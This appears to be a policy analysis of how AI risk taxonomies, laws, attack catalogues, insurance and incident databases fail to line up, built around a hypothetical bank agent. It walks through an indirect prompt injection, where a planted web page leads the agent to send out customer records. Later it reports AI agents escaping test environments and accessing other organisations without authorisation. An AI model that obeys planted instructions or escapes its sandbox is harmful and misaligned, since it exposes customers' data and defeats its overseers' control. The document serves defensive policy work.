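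| Ogbanufe and Agrawal | 52 ATLAS case studies with OWASP's ten weaknesses | The two researchers | Substantial but uneven alignment |
| La Malfa and colleagues | 15 workplace risks with ten classifications | The researchers, using their own list | Operational failures missing from eight of the ten |

The two studies of official documents used different texts, categories and scorers but found much the same pattern. Officials and companies write most about making AI systems secure, reliable and controllable, and least about what AI may do to jobs, inequality and the distribution of power. I think that agreement is more informative than either study's headline number, because both numbers depend on how the risks are divided into categories.

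Comparisons between detailed lists make it harder to blame the mismatch on governments alone, because specialists who write for different purposes also leave out much of what the others include. There are several academic taxonomies, and a government that covered one of them would still score badly against several of the others.

None of the four studies compared a government framework with an attack catalogue such as ATLAS, which is the comparison the bank's engineer most needs. The Repository has only one subdomain for security, and a law with a paragraph of measures for securing AI systems could get the top score there without distinguishing between any of the techniques in ATLAS. Security is the most covered risk in the federal documents, but it is also the one where scoring against 24 risks is likely to hide the most missing detail.

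### When a blank is not a gap

A law can cover a risk without naming it. The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident, for instance, applies whatever the cause. A scorer who searched that definition for prompt injection would find no mention of it, but a prompt injection that caused serious and irreversible disruption to the power grid would still count as a serious incident.

AGORA generally leaves out the many useful laws that don't mention AI. The effect is easiest to see in finance. Hung and colleagues compared the federal documents with the ratings of 272 experts, who judged finance and insurance "extremely vulnerable" to 17 of the 24 risks. Yet only 20% of the documents that cover AI-assisted fraud, scams and manipulation mention the sector. Of the 14 sectors in the study, finance had the largest gap between its vulnerability and how often the documents mentioned it.

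Banks that use AI are still subject to laws that don't mention it. Fraud is illegal whether the fraudster uses a chatbot or a forged letter, and a law against discriminatory lending can apply to credit software. Hung and colleagues make this point about finance and health care, which are both heavily regulated by general rules. They add that AI may still create problems those rules don't fully address, such as decisions that nobody can explain.

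Measured coverage also depends on how finely the benchmark divides a subject. The single line on privacy in NIST's framework gets full credit against a list with one privacy entry. NIST's own attack catalogue has nine privacy entries for generative AI, and the same line covers all nine if a general instruction counts as coverage, or none if it doesn't. The measured coverage changes even though the framework and the work the bank has to do stay the same.

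A high score can be misleading too. Hung and colleagues give their top score to detailed measures, but they point out that it doesn't test whether those measures are feasible or effective. *Exploring Known Unknowns in the AI Regulatory Landscape*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, argues for moving from counting "governance inputs" to measuring "governance outcomes". It compares this to the Basel Accords, international banking standards that turn the vague aim of safe banks into numbers an auditor can check. For AI, it suggests measures such as how quickly regulators investigate, how often they enforce the rules, and how many incidents occur per hour of use.

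Until someone collects these figures, the practical way to interpret a blank is to check whether another rule covers the same harm. Ordinary consumer law may well be enough for the bank's invented fee waiver, but it may not be enough for damage caused by several companies' AI agents interacting, because the rules on who is accountable for an agent's actions are still underdeveloped. An AI law that mentioned neither problem would get the same score for both.

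## What does the mismatch cost the people who defend AI systems?

Suppose the bank turns its chatbot into an agent that can look up accounts, read web pages and send messages. A customer asks about a disputed payment to an online shop, so the agent opens the shop's website. An attacker has planted instructions there for any AI system that reads the page. The agent follows them and sends other customers' records to the attacker, who has never contacted the bank.

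The incident is imaginary but realistic. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites EchoLeak, a similar flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant that an attacker could exploit without the victim clicking on anything. The paper also describes what the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. An agent with all three, like the bank's new one, is open to this kind of theft, and the only sure defence is to remove one of them.

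### One incident under seven schemes

The bank's staff could reasonably look this incident up in seven places.

| Scheme | How it classifies the incident | What the bank would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| MITRE ATLAS | Indirect prompt injection, then exfiltration | Nothing |
| OWASP list for language models | Prompt injection; sensitive information disclosure; arguably excessive agency | Nothing |
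| OWASP list for agents | A redirected goal and misused tools | Nothing |
| NIST Generative AI Profile | Information security; data privacy | Its own records of how it mapped, measured and managed the risks, if it adopted the framework |
| EU AI Act | No category for the attack; the agent is a system with a disclosure duty | That customers knew they were dealing with a machine |
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | A personal data breach | What happened, its effects, the bank's response, and that security was appropriate |
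| ISO/IEC 42001 | No category for the attack; possibly a failed control | An audit trail, a list of chosen controls with reasons, and corrective action |

ATLAS, OWASP's list for language models and the NIST Profile each have one label for how an attacker gets in and another for the data loss that follows, so an engineer could match their labels fairly easily. Data protection law covers only the loss, and would apply equally if a clerk emailed the records to the wrong customer. The AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001 have no category for either.

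The bank may have met the AI Act's disclosure duty and still lost the records. If it let the same agent judge loan applications, the Act's high-risk duties would apply, even though the attack would be the same.

The bank's staff would also need different evidence. The engineer wants the hostile page and a log of each step the agent took. The data protection officer wants to know how many customers the leak affected and what the attacker could do with their records. An ISO auditor wants proof that someone assessed the risk before launch, chose controls and fixed whatever failed. The logs would help all three, but would not be enough for any of them.

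Someone at the bank has to make most of the links between these sources by hand. As with membership inference, the ATLAS entry doesn't cover the bank's legal duties, and the legal definition of a breach doesn't help the engineer choose next month's tests. Huwyler links his categories to parts of the NIST framework, but he puts prompt injection under misuse and leaked personal data under privacy, so this one incident gets two entries with different links.

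### Several registers for one agent

Dhiman describes how the duplication starts. A security team adopts ISO/IEC 42001 because it resembles the information security standard the team already follows. Risk managers and engineers adopt the NIST framework, while the lawyers study the AI Act. Each group then keeps its own inventory of AI systems and its own risk register. The bank's agent could appear in all three registers with a different rating in each, and somebody would have to update all three after the incident. Dhiman doesn't measure the burden of this duplication and leaves that to future work.

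*SCITUS* (Etemad, 2026) presents a framework for meeting Canada's federal and provincial AI rules together, and compares it with the experience of 15 organisations that dealt with each jurisdiction separately. Those organisations took 12 to 16 weeks, or 192 to 256 hours of work, to assess each AI system. They produced three to five sets of documents, in which 60–70% of the content overlapped, and still missed an average of 15% of the requirements. Outside experts, where needed, cost another $45,000 to $75,000 per system. Keeping the paperwork current took 40 to 60 hours a year.

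These figures are probably rough, despite their unusual detail. Etemad's company is behind the framework, and he doesn't explain how the organisations recorded their time. The figures look more like estimates built from round numbers than records of work done, since the hours come to exactly 16 a week at both ends of the range and the weeks come to exactly three or four for each of four jurisdictions.

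Etemad's figures also concern several sets of rules, not the gap between a government framework and an attack catalogue. He found 23 requirements that overlapped between jurisdictions and only two potential conflicts. So most of the extra work seems to come from describing the same measures in different formats, which should be easier to fix than conflicting requirements. The gap between ATLAS and a law may be harder to close, because they often describe different things.

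Two commercial surveys give figures but don't isolate the effect of the mismatch. Sophos' *Is compliance complexity outpacing IT capacity* covers 5,000 IT and cybersecurity leaders in 17 countries. Their organisations follow a median of five compliance standards, and their teams spend 39% of their time on compliance. That figure includes all cybersecurity compliance, and a team following one standard would still spend some time on it, so the survey doesn't show how much the other four add.

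Continuum GRC's *2026 AI Governance Benchmark Report* estimates that keeping inventories, risk reviews and policies current takes about 180 hours a year by hand, or $22,500 at $125 an hour, and 55 hours with automation. Continuum GRC sells the automation. A company would also have to do some of this work even if every framework used the same categories. Duplicated compliance work has been estimated, but nobody has measured how much of it mismatched categories cause.

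### Findings that compliance staff cannot use

*Preparing Defenders of AI Systems* (2025) reviews the main frameworks from a defender's point of view. It was published by the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group that develops security guidance, with contributors from Google, Amazon, Cisco, IBM and other companies. The paper names an "abstraction mismatch" as the hardest problem. Some documents help a board decide how much risk to accept, and others explain how to manipulate arrays of numbers. Security teams have to improvise much of the guidance in between. The paper concludes that organisations need "translation layers that don't yet exist".

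At the bank, an engineer might report that planted instructions worked in 8 of 100 tests. A compliance officer can't tell from that result whether the bank is breaking the law or how many customers could be harmed. If a policy demands "adequate safeguards," the engineer can't tell whether 8 is too many.

An earlier draft of CoSAI's *Preparing Defenders of AI Systems* lists the documents that suit each job. Executives get three, including NIST's AI framework. The staff who watch for attacks get six, including ATLAS and OWASP's list for language models. These two lists share no documents. The chief information security officer's list overlaps with both, so that person probably does much of the translating between the two groups.

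CoSAI also found gaps in individual documents:

| Document | Main use | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's AI frameworks | Managing risk systematically | Practical ways to reduce each risk; allowance for models that change constantly |
| Zero Trust Maturity Model, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA | Controlling who can reach an AI system | Advice on the behaviour of the AI itself |
| MITRE ATLAS | Understanding how attackers work | Playbooks for defence |
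| OWASP list for language models | Quick, practical fixes | Other kinds of AI; a fit with company-wide risk management |
| Amazon's Generative AI Security Scoping Matrix | Deciding who is responsible for what | Detailed technical steps |
| AI Risk Repository | Discovering risks | Advice on reducing them |

Some of this is now out of date. ATLAS now includes mitigations, but these are general measures, not a playbook listing what the person on duty should do first. In November 2025, OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks for AI Model Signing* (2025) announced that CoSAI had published a framework for responding to AI incidents, which addresses part of CoSAI's own complaint.

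CoSAI says that teams waste time reconciling terms but doesn't measure how much. Its example, which contrasts NIST's "Model Security" with ATLAS's "ML Attack Staging", isn't very convincing either. Attack staging is an attacker's preparation, so the two terms don't name the same thing.

The barrier between technical and compliance staff may also be lower than CoSAI implies. CCB's *Looking back at the 2026 EU MITRE ATT&CK® Community Workshop* (2026), from Belgium's national cybersecurity centre, describes a presentation on ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue. The speakers argued that, with good communication, staff from risk teams up to the board can use ATT&CK as a common language. The workshop report doesn't test that claim, and security teams have had far longer to get used to ATT&CK than to ATLAS. Still, it suggests that some of the problem is training and presentation, which changing the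 categories wouldn't fix.

### Legal duties that engineers cannot test

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to have "appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity". An automated test needs a number, but the Act doesn't give one. *Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) proposes a way to choose it.

The provider starts with the level of robustness it claimed in its technical documentation and subtracts a declared tolerance for decline. The result can't fall below a floor, which comes from a published benchmark or, eventually, an official standard:

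required level = the higher of (floor) and (claimed level − tolerance)

Suppose a supplier claims that its loan-assessment agent resists 95% of test attacks, with a tolerance of 3 percentage points and a floor of 90%. The agent would have to resist at least 92%. If the supplier claimed only 91%, the floor of 90% would apply instead.

This makes the judgement visible but doesn't remove it, because somebody still has to pick the floor and the tolerance. It also gives suppliers a slight incentive to claim less, since a lower claim sets an easier target, down to the floor. Still, a regulator can challenge a declared number more easily than a vague assurance.

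Paul and Nandy turned the Act's technical requirements into 43 checks and tried them on two systems. One was an advisory chatbot they classed as high-risk. A team of lawyers and engineers had audited it by hand in 72 hours and found eight problems. The automated checks found the same eight in 18 hours, 14 of which people spent reviewing what the software had flagged.

Test attacks extracted the chatbot's hidden instructions 23% of the time and got it to give prohibited advice 8% of the time. Staff reviewed only 50 of its 12,000 daily answers. The company rebuilt the chatbot's document collection every week, and over six weeks the chatbot's rate of false answers rose from 3.2% to 7.1%. Nobody reassessed the risk, although risk management is supposed to be continuous under the law.

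The 72 hours are a real measurement of the time it takes to check one system against one law, which most sources don't provide. The saving is less certain. The 18 hours appear to leave out the work of writing the checks, though a company could spread that work over many systems. Paul and Nandy also judged failures by their own reading of the Act. The duties for this kind of system don't apply yet, so regulators have had little chance to say which numbers they would accept.

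These rules don't cover the bank's customer-service agent, but its engineer faces the same problem, because data protection law also requires "appropriate" security without specifying how well a system must resist prompt injection.

### Warnings that are hard to share

After an ordinary break-in, the bank can send other banks the address of the attacker's server or the digital fingerprint of a malicious file, and their systems can block it automatically. The earlier draft from CoSAI lists the lack of such intelligence about attacks on AI as a key gap. It proposes extending STIX, a standard format for sharing threat information, to cover the signs of these attacks.

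Part of the difficulty comes from the attacks themselves, and better labels wouldn't remove it. In the worked incident, the bank could share the address of the hostile page, but the attacker could move the instructions to another page and reword them, so a list of forbidden sentences would soon be useless. CoSAI advises investigators to look for patterns in prompts across many sessions, which takes more skill than blocking an address.

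Labels matter more for counting attacks. If one bank records a data breach, another records prompt injection and a third records an agent failure, an industry group could easily miss that all three suffered the same type of attack. MITRE has tried to speed up information sharing with a first "rapid response" report, part of a process for analysing major AI incidents soon after they happen. None of these sources estimates how many attacks better sharing would have prevented, so this harm is plausible but unmeasured.

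### Whether insurance would pay

The bank might hope its insurer will cover the loss. Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, using mostly insurers' public materials. Three people independently coded each of the 1,430 combinations. In 969, the product was unrelated to the threat or there was too little evidence to assign a position. Of the other 461, they coded 53% as covered, 28% as unclear and 20% as excluded.

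The coverage figure is an upper bound because the researchers counted a threat as covered if an insurer named it on its website, even though the contract might cover less.

Insurance policies can classify the same event differently. Leung and colleagues give the example of an attack that spreads through linked accounts, which could be a cyber incident under one policy, an agent failure under another, and an excluded AI loss under a general liability policy. The bank's incident could start a similar dispute over which policy applies. Leung and colleagues expect cyber insurance to remain the main cover for prompt injection, with AI policies filling some of the gaps. None of the 26 products explicitly covers or excludes the lethal trifecta, the combination that made the bank's agent vulnerable.

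Leung and colleagues admit that the number 55 partly reflects how finely they divided the threats. For instance, they list typed and planted prompt injection separately so that readers can trace each entry back to the OWASP and MITRE lists, although the two nearly always go together for insurance purposes. That is a sensible reason, but splitting one well-covered threat in two would raise the share of covered combinations even if no insurer changed a policy.

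A companion study matched the same threats with 3,054 publicly documented incidents. The number of products covering a threat had little to do with how often it caused incidents. Seven products covered model drift, for which the study found no incidents, while only three covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat. The count for drift may be too low, because news outlets rarely report a model's gradual decline.

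The insurance study measures how unclear the market is but not what that costs, because insurers have published almost no data on AI claims. Much of the uncertainty also comes from the wording of policies. Even with a perfect link between ATLAS and the NIST Profile, a court would still have to decide whether planted instructions count as unauthorised access to a computer.

### One control library, for those who can afford it

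Large companies can reduce duplicated work by describing each control once and linking it to every document that calls for it. The bank would record its limits on what the agent may send outside, attach the test results, and show the same record to the ISO auditor and the data protection authority. Dhiman recommends a single register of this kind. *AI Trust OS* (2026) reports an automated version that collected evidence once and applied it to five sets of rules, including ISO/IEC 42001, the AI Act and a US law on health data.

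Linking a control to a rule doesn't prove that the control is sufficient. *AI Trust OS* matched the AI Act's article on data governance to a check on where the company stored its data. That article also requires providers to examine their data for possible biases, which the check doesn't cover. A library can save the bank from collecting evidence twice, but someone who understands each rule still has to judge whether the evidence is good enough.

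*Top 5 Takeaways from the 2026 IT Risk and Compliance Benchmark Report*, from the vendor Hyperproof, reports that 86% of the organisations it surveyed have a dedicated team for governance, risk and compliance. But a central team like this doesn't necessarily keep a single library, and Hyperproof cautions that centralising the work doesn't guarantee better results.

A large company can even write its own taxonomy. Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025) list 19 attacker objectives, 40 techniques, 112 subtechniques and 25 categories of harmful content in *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*. They compared Cisco's framework with its rivals on seven features, giving their own full marks on all seven and ATLAS full marks on one. They gave ATLAS no credit for covering systems with several agents or tools, which looks harsh now that MITRE has added so many agent techniques.

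Independent specialists do the same on a smaller scale. In *Making Sense of Security for AI*, Zeltser presents a matrix that he and Sounil Yu wrote because existing frameworks "each cover one slice of the work". These efforts may well help the people who adopt them, but they give everyone else another list to compare.

There is much less evidence about smaller organisations. Much of the work is the same however many agents an organisation has, since a credit union with one agent has to understand most of the same laws and lists as a bank with fifty. Continuum GRC's 180 hours would take one employee more than a month but would be a tiny share of a global bank's staff time.

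Etemad acknowledges that small and medium-sized organisations may lack the staff and expertise to apply his framework, and suggests simplified versions. His example of a 250-person company that finishes its assessment in four weeks instead of ten is hypothetical. He also says that some organisations put off using AI until the law is clearer, or comply only with the strictest rules, which can leave them in breach of others.

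A small organisation can pass some of the work to its suppliers. Paul and Nandy point out that, under the AI Act, a company that uses someone else's model can usually rely on the developer's summary of the training data and document only the parts it controls. That would save the credit union a lot of work, but it wouldn't have prevented the worked incident, because the supplier wasn't the one who chose to give the agent customer records, access to the open web and a way to send messages.

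OWASP's list for language models may be the most realistic starting point for a credit union with no security researchers. It is short and includes prompt injection and excessive agency, the two weaknesses that mattered most in this case. The credit union would still need a lawyer to advise it on what to do after the records were lost.

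## What does the mismatch cost regulators and national risk planners?

After its customers' records are stolen, the bank mainly has to fix one agent. A financial regulator would want to know how many other banks had lost records the same way, and a national risk planner would want to know whether such thefts deserve money that could go to flood defences instead. Both would also need to know which agency should act. Inconsistent categories make these questions harder to answer. But a government can also fail because it lacks legal powers, staff or political will, which a better taxonomy won't provide.

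### Counting incidents

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or, under some definitions, nearly did. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) compares the main definitions. The AI Incident Database (AIID), a public collection that relies on news reports and volunteers, includes alleged harm and near harm to people, property or the environment. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, counts only actual harm, such as an injury, a disruption of critical infrastructure or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights.

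The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident also requires actual harm. Article 73 gives companies two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days to report a death and 15 days to report any other serious incident. The article applies only to high-risk systems, though a separate article covers general-purpose models with systemic risk.

Small changes to the bank's theft would change who counts it:

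| Version of the event | AI Incident Database | OECD definition | Article 73 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer-service agent sends records to an attacker | Included, if someone submits it | Probably an incident, as a breach of data protection law | No report, because the agent isn't high-risk |
| A loan-assessment agent leaks the same records | Included, if someone submits it | Probably an incident | Arguably reportable within 15 days, once the high-risk duties apply |
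| A filter blocks the message just in time | Included as near harm | Not an incident | No report |
| One web page tricks customer-service agents at 40 banks | One entry or 40 | One incident or 40, since a "series of events" can be one incident | No report |

For the last version, a regulator could reasonably count 40 incidents, one or none. Sidhu and colleagues list this as an open problem in the field because nobody has settled whether a failure that recurs, or harms many people through separate deployments, is one incident or many.

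The choice of what to count can greatly change a trend. For *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (2026), Mengesha, Owen and colleagues used a language model to search the AI Incident Database for cases in which chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm among US users, or failed to discourage it. The model found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The two from 2024 each described one suicide. The 12 from 2025 consisted of six individual cases, three safety tests and three composite accounts, one of which drew on a statement by OpenAI about its users. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that these 12 entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful conversations.

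The problem therefore grew sixfold by number of entries and at least 5,000-fold by number of harms. Neither figure measures how much more dangerous chatbots became. Most of the increase in harms presumably comes from the composite accounts, which each cover many people and had no equivalent among the 2024 entries.

Incident databases are also hard to combine. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) compared the May 2024 versions of the AIID (657 incidents) and the AIAAIC repository (905 incidents). They shared only six data fields, such as the date and the developer. AIAAIC recorded the sector and country, while the AIID recorded who was harmed. The financial regulator could have found banking incidents in AIAAIC and learned about the victims in the AIID, but she would have had to match the entries herself.

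Some of AIAAIC's entries might not count as incidents elsewhere. Agarwal and Nene point to one about Adobe training an image generator on competitors' images, and another about scientific journals publishing papers with AI-generated introductions. They argue that the second doesn't meet the OECD's definition.

Some of this variety is harmless. Sidhu and colleagues distinguish definitions, which cause friction when they differ because they determine who has legal duties, from taxonomies, which can usefully coexist because they answer different questions. One taxonomy might classify an incident by why the system failed and another by who was hurt, and an investigator may well want both. Reclassifying old records is also fairly easy now. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used 1,200 AIID incidents that a language model had already sorted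 into the AI Risk Repository's categories.

Software can't classify an incident that nobody reported. Abraham and colleagues argue that incident databases can't measure risk without data on how widely people use the systems and what share of incidents are reported. If reports of leaks from banks' AI agents doubled next year, the reason might be that the agents had become less secure, that twice as many banks were using them, or that journalists had become more interested.

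Self-driving cars are an exception. California requires every company that tests them on public roads to report collisions, and the state also records how many miles the cars drive themselves, so analysts can calculate collisions per mile. The AIID, by contrast, had 75 self-driving incidents from July 2014 to February 2025. It had none in 57% of the months, and the average reporting delay was 170 days. Abraham and colleagues tried to identify the stage each type of incident had reached, from no recorded cases through rapid growth to rare and under control. They found statistical models weren't good enough to do this alone, and recommended a panel of experts who use the models as one source of evidence.

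California's data are better because of a legal reporting duty and a mileage record, not a better taxonomy of car crashes. Most other AI has no comparable duty or record. In the EU, Mengesha and colleagues note, reports about high-risk systems go to national authorities and those about systemic-risk models go to the AI Office, and nobody has to combine or publish them. The frontier AI laws in California and New York apply to only a handful of developers and don't require public disclosure. Illinois has since passed its own law with incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

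Even if all these authorities adopted the OECD's definition, the financial regulator still couldn't count thefts like the bank's, because the bank would report a data breach and would have no duty under these laws to report an AI incident. Inconsistent definitions distort existing counts, but the lack of reporting duties looks like the larger problem because it means many counts are never made.

A different definition of "incident" could at least reveal near misses. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes that developers write a "national security case" before they release a frontier model, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model doesn't pose an unacceptable threat. Any later event that weakens a claim in the argument would be an incident, and the developer would have to report it within 24 hours. If a developer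 had claimed that its model couldn't help an amateur find and exploit software flaws, one amateur's success with the model's help would be an incident even if he did no damage.

This definition should adapt well to new threats, because it doesn't depend on a fixed list of harms. But it would make companies hard to compare, since a developer that claimed less would have fewer claims to weaken. Ortega would also give a government agency the authority to investigate incidents and order developers to improve their security. Without that authority, the new definition would mainly add paperwork.

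### Ranking national risks

Australia doesn't have a national risk assessment, according to The Strategist's *AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025). In 2025 the charity Good Ancestors tried out what one might contain for AI. It asked 64 experts in AI, public policy, cybersecurity, national security and law to assess five threats using the UK government's method of scoring likelihood and impact. The table shows the results from Good Ancestors' *Horizon 2* (2025), a submission to the Australian government. The last three columns show the share of experts who chose each answer.

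| Threat | Definition | Likely to cause at least moderate harm within five years | Impact would be significant or worse | Government measures inadequate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable agent actions | An agent pursues the intended goal incompetently | 71% | 48% | 78% |
| Unauthorised agent actions | An agent competently pursues a goal its user didn't intend | 47% | 43% | 80% |
| Open-weight misuse | Someone removes the safeguards from a model that anyone can download | 52% | 67% | 86% |
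| Access to dangerous capabilities | A model helps people carry out cyberattacks or build weapons | 33% | 77% | 84% |
| Loss of control | An AI system escapes human control, for example by copying itself | 18% | 74% | 93% |

"Likely" meant a chance of at least 55%. Moderate harm started at 9 deaths or A$20 million in economic cost, and significant harm at 41 deaths or A$200 million.

The experts' top priority was access to dangerous capabilities. The Strategist reports that they gave it a 40–50% chance of causing at least moderate harm within five years, and expected that harm to be 201 to 1,000 deaths or A$2–20 billion in damage a year. They thought loss of control was less likely, at 10–20%, but typically rated its impact "catastrophic", meaning more than 1,000 deaths or more than A$20 billion in damage. The Strategist compares this with the UK's assessment of pandemics, and argues that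 all five AI threats exceed traditional dangers such as terrorist attacks on public transport.

Those comparisons are less reliable than they look, partly because the exercise grouped threats more broadly than UK officials do. UK officials score one described scenario at a time, such as a particular kind of attack on a railway, while the Australian experts scored broad categories, one of which includes both hacking and biological weapons. A broad category covers more possible events, so it will tend to look more likely than a single scenario even if the underlying dangers are equal.

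UK officials also assess malicious acts over two years, while Good Ancestors used five years for everything. If the danger is constant over time, a 40–50% chance of access to dangerous capabilities over five years is equivalent to about 18–24% over two. The UK reserves its highest likelihood score for risks above 25%, so this risk would fall below the top band if both used two years.

Some of the threats also overlap. If someone strips the safeguards from a downloadable model and uses it to plan a chemical attack, the event fits both open-weight misuse and access to dangerous capabilities, so a planner who added up the five threats would count it twice.

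Good Ancestors campaigns for an Australian AI Act and an AI safety institute, so it has an interest in alarming results. Still, for each threat, between 78% and 93% of a fairly varied group of experts found existing measures inadequate. That is good evidence that these experts were dissatisfied, though it doesn't show what better measures would achieve.

A larger study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), produced even more alarming numbers. It surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about the AI Risk Repository's 24 kinds of risk. The study used three rounds of the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings and reasons, read one another's answers, and can then change their minds.

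The experts estimated that 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by late 2030 if companies and governments carried on as usual, with no new measures aimed at AI. With pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, they still put all 24 at 5% or more and five above 10%. Those five were dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and concentrated power.

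The two thresholds for "catastrophic" are very different. The Australian threshold was more than 1,000 deaths in Australia, while Saeri and colleagues required more than a million deaths, more than US$100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something intangible, such as democracy. A planner who put both sets of results in one table would be comparing disasters whose death thresholds differ by a factor of a thousand. Even within the Delphi study, one expert may have had a million deaths in mind and another a financial loss of US$100 billion, which is much easier to imagine within five years. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds for different kinds of harm may not be equivalent.

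The two exercises aren't fully independent either. Alexander Saeri contributed to the Australian report, and Greg Sadler, who led that report, is a co-author of the Delphi study. Any agreement between their results is therefore slightly weaker evidence than agreement between two unconnected groups.

The way a list divides risks can also change which ones appear to matter. Suppose a government decides to fund work only on AI risks with at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years. Three separate risks, each with an 8% chance, all miss the cut. If the planner merges them into one category, and they are independent of one another, the chance that at least one of them happens is:

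1 − (1 − 0.08)³ = 1 − 0.92³ ≈ 0.22

The merged category has a 22% chance and easily qualifies for funding. It would rank slightly above dangerous capabilities, which the Delphi experts put at 21.5%.

The same thing happens in reverse when a planner splits a category. The experts gave "weapons and cyberattacks" a 21% chance of catastrophe if nothing changed. The category includes malicious software, autonomous weapons, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. If a planner split it into three independent and equally likely risks, each would have a chance of about 7.6%, and all three would lose their funding even though the total danger was the same.

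These results depend on how the risks are related. Merging the three 8% risks would give a chance of 8% if they always occurred together and 24% if they never did. Saeri and colleagues didn't estimate how the 24 risks combine, and they expect catastrophes to be correlated, so multiplying the 18 highest figures together wouldn't give the chance that at least one catastrophe happens. They also say that 10% is a convenient reference level, not an objective threshold, and that small changes to the severity definitions could move individual risks across it.

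Even the wording of the question affected the rankings. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth of the 24 risks when every expert could name three top concerns, but 20th for severity, which only experts in each risk rated. This difference in who answered might explain some of the gap.

A planner can avoid some of these problems by scoring scenarios of similar breadth, as UK officials try to do, or by comparing protective measures instead of risks. For instance, better protection against the theft of a powerful model could reduce the danger from cyberattacks, biological weapons and several other listed risks, and its value wouldn't depend on how the list divides them.

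Classification can badly distort a ranking, but it doesn't explain why Australia lacks an official one. A charity ranked five threats with a borrowed method and 64 volunteers, and according to The Strategist, the method, definitions and test scenarios are available to regulators and security agencies. The government could repeat the exercise with classified information and better-matched scenarios.

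### Deciding who is responsible

The experts in the Delphi study gave the most responsibility for AI risks to the developers of general-purpose AI and to "governance actors", a single group of governments, regulators and standards bodies. They may be right, but a minister couldn't use this finding to decide which agency should deal with the bank's agent.

In Australia, no agency appears to be responsible for general-purpose AI. The medicines regulator can deal with AI in medical devices and the aviation regulator with AI in aircraft, but "no regulator is addressing the risks of general-purpose AI", Sadler says in Australians for AI Safety's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025), a press release about the stress test.

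This gap comes partly from classification. Australia divides responsibility by sector, and a general-purpose model doesn't belong to any one sector. A financial regulator could ask a bank why it gave an agent access to so many records, but might have little power over the company that made the underlying model. According to the press release, existing regulators could handle some of the risks if they had enough resources and coordinated their work, so the gap is also a problem of staffing and management.

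Political will seems to matter more than a clearer taxonomy. The Australian government had already proposed mandatory rules for high-risk AI, so officials evidently knew that something was missing. But it left those rules out of its National AI Plan, according to Scimex's *National AI plan shifts away from 'mandatory guardrails'*. It also scrapped its plan for an advisory body of AI experts, as Bello y Villarino and Fraser (2026) report in *Australia’s official plan for AI safety*. A clearer taxonomy might have made the gap easier to explain to ministers, but they decided against the government's original proposal for filling it.

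The EU has the powers Australia lacks, and its difficulty is closer to a true classification problem. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three other organisations. The EU's AI Office decided that the documents both companies had volunteered were insufficient and sent them formal requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

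Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies. Some argue that its research exemption covers these tests. The exemption covers research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. The companies could argue that they designed the tests to stay inside a laboratory. Hugging Face could reply that its computers are part of the real world, whatever the testers intended.

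Both readings are plausible. If intention determines whether the Act applies, a developer could avoid its duties when it loses control of a test. If the outcome determines it, a developer wouldn't know whether the Act covered an experiment until the experiment had gone wrong. The outcome-based reading might discourage some useful safety research, but it would also give developers a strong reason to build secure test environments.

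EU law has no category for a test that escapes. Lawmakers could create one by amending the exemption, or a court could do so by interpreting the text. A better attack catalogue wouldn't settle whether the Hugging Face break-in as a whole was research. MITRE ATLAS could probably describe each step, and lawyers would still disagree.

The incident definitions don't fill the gap either. A break-in with no deaths, injuries or serious property damage might not be a "serious incident" under the EU Act. Under California's law, loss of control over a frontier model qualifies only if it causes death or bodily injury. An escape without injuries could still qualify if the model deceived its developer in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk, but ordinary carelessness with a test environment wouldn't be enough.

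As of 6 December 2026, the European Commission was still assessing the companies' replies. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations could begin that month and lead to fines of up to 3% of annual sales. An investigation may settle the dispute over the exemption. Without one, outsiders may find it hard to tell whether the Commission held back because of the legal category or because it lacked the will to enforce it.

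Members of the US Congress have proposed a new regulator to fill a similar gap. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals for frontier AI. All three would place the regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Proposal | Who would test models | Main power or duty | Dangers it singles out |
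|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards | Catastrophic risk, in the July version |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Government approval before release | Dangerous advanced models in general |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | Government safety standards and developer liability | Unintended actions against outsiders; AI research with too little human oversight |

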